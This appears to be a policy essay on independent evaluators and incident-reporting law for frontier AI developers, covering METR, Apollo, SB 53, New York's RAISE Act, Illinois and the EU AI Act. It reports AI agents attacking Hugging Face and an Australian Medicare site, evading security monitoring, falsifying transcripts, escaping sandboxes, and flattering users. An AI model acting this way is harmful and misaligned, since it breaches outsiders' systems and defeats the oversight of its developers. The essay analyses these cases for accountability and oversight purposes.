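Anthropic began giving six METR researchers employee-level access on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports and may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer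 data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may describe the removals and say whether it considers them justified.

On paper, these are the best terms any developer has offered. Much depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. McCandlish says the heavily redacted November report was a separate project that began well before the embedding. If the embedded team's first report is as heavily redacted, the new rules will have changed little.

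METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the developer they assess. METR is funded by donations and recently raised commitments of about $71 million, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. It still needs Anthropic to grant it access, and the published terms don't stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

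"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure. He is right that six people will miss things, but in three days they put in as much time as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent on site in total.

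The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November each set a defined question:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
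- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an internal model did most of the damage in July.

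The terms for Apollo's reports are better. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which discourages OpenAI from refusing too freely. But an employee's account of a bad decision may still never appear unless a document supports it.

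Employees may have another reason to keep quiet. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the METR review of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

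OpenAI's approach of fixing the question in advance suits a planned assessment better than an investigation, because after a failure the most important question is often one that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Still, a team with a clear question and a deadline is likely to produce an answer, while one with unrestricted access may have more material than it can review. OpenAI also calls these agreements a first phase.

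### What an air-accident investigator can do

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation, not an investigator chosen by the airline. The board is a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator. Its staff can enter the site, take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, and compel people to produce documents and testimony. The airline and the manufacturer supply experts to help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best. The board lets the companies propose conclusions, but keeps them out of the analysis and doesn't let them edit the report.

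The board can recommend changes but can't order them. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons if it refuses. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the board's reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages.

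| Review | Scope | Access | Editing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company postmortem | Company | Company | Company | Company decides |
| OpenAI's board committee | Safety evaluations and releases | Briefings from leaders | OpenAI decides what to publish | Can delay a release with the full board |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Dates set by OpenAI, questions agreed | OpenAI supplied the data | OpenAI could remove anything non-public | No duty |
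| METR on Anthropic's incidents | The four incidents | Wide, for eight weeks at first | Terms not published | No duty |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Harm by agents inside companies | Four companies volunteered | Companies approved non-public evidence | No duty |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | Removals in narrow categories | No duty |
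| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreed with each one | Selected records and staff | OpenAI may remove confidential material | No duty |
| US air-accident board | The board | Guaranteed by law | The board | Transport department must reply |

The main argument for copying this model is that an investigator with legal powers doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. It could have asked OpenAI who advised against stopping the run on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July, and it would have no reason to soften its report in order to be invited back. It could also trace a fault across companies, and could have covered the incidents in Irregular's tests in a single report.

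Aviation also shows how to preserve evidence. Airliners have to carry recorders that survive a crash. Anthropic can't confirm what one of its agents meant to do when it deleted other jobs, because nothing was recording the agent. An AI equivalent would need tamper-proof logs and a rule against deleting or locking away a model before investigators have had a chance to run it.

One objection to compulsory investigations is that developers would be less open. A company that expects one may write less down and send its lawyers to every meeting, whereas OpenAI gave METR more data than it had promised. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping the investigation reports out of damages claims, and a law on AI could do the same. But victims then have to prove their case without the best account of what went wrong.

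Keeping the evidence secret is a harder problem. An investigator of several frontier developers would hold material that rivals and foreign governments badly want. Even METR, which is small and takes security seriously, had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A government agency would be a bigger target. It could leave the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices for safety, but it would then give up some of the control that made it independent.

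The comparison with aviation also fails because it is less clear what counts as an AI accident. Everyone notices when an aircraft crashes, but Anthropic's missing classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months and apparently hurt nobody. An agency could not investigate every such gap, but if it waited for serious harm, it would miss the chance to learn from failures that caused none. Air investigations also often take a year or more, and a developer may have replaced the model twice by then. The aviation board publishes a preliminary report of the facts within weeks, which would suit AI incidents better than waiting for the full analysis.

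Finally, few people can do this work, and most of them already work for developers or for groups like METR. A new agency could start by hiring those groups and lending them its legal powers for the few incidents that harm outsiders. This would keep the expertise at METR while preventing OpenAI from choosing the dates.

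## Which failures must be reported, and which are made public?

In most cases, the law requires a developer to report a failure only if it has led to serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably had no legal duty to report most of the breakdowns they have disclosed. The two sets of rules in force as of December 2026 are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later.

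### What counts as an incident in the United States

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

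1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

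A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

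New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four-part definition, so a developer has to answer much the same question in all three states.

The definition is narrow. If a model carried out a cyberattack by itself and did $900 million of damage, that would probably not be a critical safety incident, provided nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. Only the fourth event can occur without harm, and it depends on what the model did. A staff mistake, such as forgetting to switch on a classifier or dismissing a correct alert, isn't a critical safety incident by itself, however dangerous it was.

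### What counts in Europe

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The details are in the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

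The European definition is much broader and has no billion-dollar minimum. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says it covers any death, serious physical or mental harm, permanent disruption of critical infrastructure, and large security breaches such as cyberattacks or the theft of model weights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment.

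Under the code, companies must also look for incidents they haven't noticed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. The American laws let the public report incidents to the state but don't require developers to search for them.

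### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The rules differ more in their procedures:

- In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
- In New York, it will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
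- In Illinois, it will have 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York.
- In the EU, the code gives companies 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

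All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could reward a company for investigating slowly. In New York and Illinois, it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain.

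The contents of the reports will also differ. The states require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All but Illinois also require the developer to say whether the event involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements without explaining the cause. The European code requires a root cause analysis, along with a timeline, the harm done, the chain of events and the corrections. It also requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

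A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum penalty of $3 million in New York, or 0.015 per cent of its revenue, and $600 million in Europe. The American fines are too small to change such a company's decisions by themselves. A lawsuit by the attorney general could matter more, because it might reveal a hidden failure in open court. The states can impose the main penalties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, but smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

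The European rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

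The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is less clear. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its section on incidents sets no later date. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028. The Act's wording supports the earlier date, and a cautious developer would use that date.

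### Audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. California and New York have no such requirement. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

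The auditor will have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This would give an auditor a better legal position than METR had at OpenAI, where access depended on the company's agreement. An auditor might also have found the missing classifiers at Anthropic, since the report must assess a developer's internal controls in detail. But the auditor would have had to ask about the feedback platforms, which Anthropic itself had overlooked.

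The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor will therefore check incident reporting only indirectly, because each company must follow its framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

### Five failures tested against the definitions

The table applies the current definitions to five of the failures, as if every law had been in force at the time.

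| Failure | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Probably not reportable | Unclear, because it depends on whether the update seriously harmed anyone's health |
| Anthropic's missing classifiers | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, as no harm is known |
| Accidental training on the chain of thought | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Claude's attacks on outside organisations | Probably not reportable | Unclear, because it depends on how serious the breaches were and which models the rules cover |
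| The attack on Hugging Face | Unclear, because it depends on the fourth part of the definition | Disputed, because an unreleased model did most of it |

GPT-4o's flattery wouldn't ordinarily count as a loss of control, although the state laws don't define that term. In Europe, the harm to mental health could count, but somebody would have to show that the update contributed to it. The reported crises don't establish this, and the worst version was available for only a few days.

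The missing classifiers could raise a different legal problem under California law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk rating that relied partly on safeguards that weren't running on its feedback platforms. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic didn't know about the gap, so it has a good argument that it acted in good faith, but it's harder to say whether publishing the rating without checking was reasonable.

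Accidental training on the chain of thought can weaken the reporting system without being reportable itself. Under the fourth part of the American definition, a model's deception of its developer counts only if the developer notices it. If training has taught the model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, the developer may find and report fewer cases even if deception has become more common.

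Claude's attacks probably fall outside the American definition because the known damage was far below $1 billion, nobody is known to have been hurt, and the models mostly stated openly what they were doing. The attacks fit the European category of cyberattacks better. Publishing a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems looks serious, but a regulator might disagree because the library removed it within an hour.

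The attack on Hugging Face is the hardest case under American law. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. Some agents also experimented with falsifying their transcripts. This looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring program and that the incident didn't demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The first argument is reasonable for some of the falsified transcripts but weaker for the evaded security checks. The second depends on what "materially increased" means, which the law doesn't define. Hundreds of agents had attacked a company on their own initiative, so the safer reading is that OpenAI should have reported the incident.

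OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and published its first account the next day, two weeks before a report to California would have been due. But a public post doesn't replace a formal report, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one because the state keeps those reports confidential.

### Do unreleased models and safety tests count?

The three American laws cover unreleased models because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a serious weakness before it causes an incident, but they too are confidential.

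The answer is less certain in Europe. The Next Web argues that the duties begin when a company places a model on the market. On this reading, they may not cover the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, the law firm network act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the code's duties apply across a model's entire lifecycle, including before deployment.

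These two readings partly address different questions. A duty that covers a model's whole life could apply during the training of a model that a company later sells, and still not cover a research model that it never sells.

However, about 5 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the European market, the rules would cover a model used in the attack on either reading. OpenAI would still have to decide whether Sol's share of the attack was itself a serious incident, though it would be odd to assess that share separately when the agents worked together.

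The American laws exempt safety tests from reporting only for deceptive behaviour, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring it out. Without this exemption, a researcher who built a test for deception would have to consider filing a report whenever the test produced it. The exemption wouldn't cover a model that killed someone by breaking out of a test. It also probably wouldn't cover the deception at Hugging Face, because that test measured hacking and wasn't designed to make agents evade OpenAI's monitoring.

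Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's response after another model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular. The spokesperson said that the evaluation had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". Those conditions are relevant to how often customers will see such behaviour, but they have little bearing on whether a regulator should know. The website's owner suffers the same intrusion whether or not the model was being tested, and reduced safeguards make tests one of the most likely places for an incident.

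Under the laws, giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report first. A model could therefore attack an outside company during a test before the public had any official document about the model.

### What the companies chose to publish

No incident-reporting law required the companies to tell the public about any of these five failures. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California will publish only anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027. New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois by 2029. Almost everything the public knows about the five failures therefore comes from voluntary disclosures by the companies, their victims, outside reviewers or journalists.

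Postmortems have given the most detail about individual failures. They can also appear quickly, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts of their hacking incidents did, but the company decides what to include. Both companies' later reports disclosed more than their first accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

System cards are published more regularly, and California now partly requires them. A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Google published its system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, a delay that would probably break the law today.

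The law leaves more room for disputes like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think, because each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A system card mostly describes a model at release, so it is unlikely to cover a fault that staff discover four months later.

Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's systems more broadly, which is why the missing classifiers appeared in one. They are also slower. The August report came out about four months after Anthropic closed the gap.

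On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six misalignment reports, the first in a more regular series. Anthropic also plans a regular process. These could help if they include embarrassing and minor cases, and if reports appear even without questions from journalists. But OpenAI's series covers how models behave, so it might not include a case where nobody switched on a safeguard. Developers could fix this by reporting oversight failures in the same series.

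When a developer removes information from its required framework or transparency report, California makes it describe and justify the removal, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. No such rule covers voluntary postmortems, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

### Tens of thousands of unpublished incidents

Ten days after OpenAI released its six reports, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The article relies on unnamed sources, who said that many of the incidents weren't yet public and that the total could grow much larger.

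In this count, "incident" meant any action by a frontier model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from a sandbox, hijacking a website, creating a message board or trying to get around a monitor. The count included failed attempts and behavior in tests where researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

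Very few of these incidents would meet the American definition of a critical safety incident. California could receive no reports in a year with tens of thousands of them, without anyone having broken the law.

Mills explains that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible to finish without escaping, and the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

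The total is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the models are without the number of runs, the kinds of tests and the share of attempts that succeeded. It could rise because monitoring has improved. The total is better evidence about disclosure. Neither company has published a breakdown that would let outsiders separate a harmless attempt in a sealed test from an attack on a real website.

The incidents that reached real systems are harder to dismiss. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CTech, that OpenAI and outside experts were going through old logs to reconstruct incidents from earlier in the year. Reuters couldn't establish how many they had found. The attack on Hugging Face had also led to the compromise of four accounts at four other companies. Of those companies, only Modal had publicly confirmed that it was affected.

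Public databases don't fill the gap. The OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) comes from a monitor that classifies incidents described in news articles. Such a database helps find patterns among known failures, but it can't include an incident that no journalist has heard about.

### The Australian Medicare case

In one of those incidents, on 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government website in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. The breach was one of a series of episodes that became public later that month.

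The notice came 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. By comparison, Anthropic took no more than three days after identifying its first three incidents to notify the victims it could reach, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials among its agents' files.

A company has some reason to wait, since an early report may name the wrong victim or exaggerate what happened. But the owner of a system can start replacing passwords and checking for stolen data after a provisional warning. A short message saying that OpenAI's agents might have gained access, with details to follow, would have let the government start its own investigation sooner.

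The reporting laws wouldn't have solved this problem. Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, the breach would count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way. Even then, OpenAI would have to tell the state, but these laws contain no general duty to tell the victim, so it could have reported the breach to California on time without telling Australia.

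A simple rule could close this gap. A developer would have to notify any outside organisation within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model had entered that organisation's systems without permission. Nobody would have to decide whether the event was catastrophic. The rule would also help when an intrusion was minor for the developer but serious for the victim, who may be the only one who knows what the affected system contains.

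### Government inquiries and the White House accord

American officials have also used their general investigative powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later, The Next Web reports. In August 2026, members of Congress demanded testimony from the heads of AI companies, according to the OECD. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported.

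On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

These inquiries could uncover information that the reporting laws don't require companies to disclose. Officials can subpoena the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged on 27 June, when they decided not to stop the test, whereas an incident report needs only a short statement of what happened. A demand to preserve documents also prevents a company from deleting evidence that later turns out to matter. But an inquiry starts only when officials already suspect something. It can take months, and the public may see little of the evidence unless the inquiry leads to a hearing or a lawsuit.

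On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that skips its audit faces only criticism. It might still encourage companies to hire auditors before Illinois requires it.

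Federal rules could replace some of the state reporting. All three states would let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report, so the state would continue to learn of incidents even if the federal standard worked poorly.

### Confidential reports or full publication?

Reformers disagree about how to handle failures that do no serious harm. One proposal is to collect reports of them confidentially. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries to see how the United States might organise reporting for AI. In aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports promptly.

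The main reason to copy this is that near misses are far more common than disasters. If there were one serious disaster for every thousand sandbox escapes, a regulator that collected reports of the escapes as well as the disasters would have a thousand cases to learn from instead of one. A company may also describe its mistakes more honestly if a report won't immediately become a headline or evidence in a lawsuit.

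Aviation is an imperfect model for AI because pilots report as individuals, whereas a developer's report would probably go through its lawyers. Employees would need their own protected channel. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they tell the attorney general about a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. That provision may not protect an employee who reports a missing safeguard if its absence broke no rule and posed no such danger.

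Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents did, according to The Next Web. Publishing these records would let more outsiders correct a company's account, as METR's reviewers did when they corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

Full publication would also have drawbacks. Records of an attack can contain stolen passwords, personal data and unrepaired flaws that a criminal could use. Companies might keep fewer records, as with compulsory investigations. Delaying publication to allow repairs and making narrow redactions would deal with much of this, but somebody other than the developer should check the redactions.

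Even when companies report incidents confidentially, an anonymous public description of a large incident may identify the developer, because only a few companies train frontier models. An agency that wants to avoid this has to make its public report vague. Readers of California's yearly totals could learn that two incidents occurred but not what to fix.

Warnings need to be fast as well as confidential. Even a 72-hour deadline would have been too slow to warn the UK's AI Security Institute, which began its own test the day after Anthropic identified its first incidents. A confidential alert to other developers and evaluators within hours, followed by a public account once the victims have made repairs, would meet both needs better than either proposal alone. The alert would need only a few facts, such as which model had attacked a real system and whether anyone else was about to test it.
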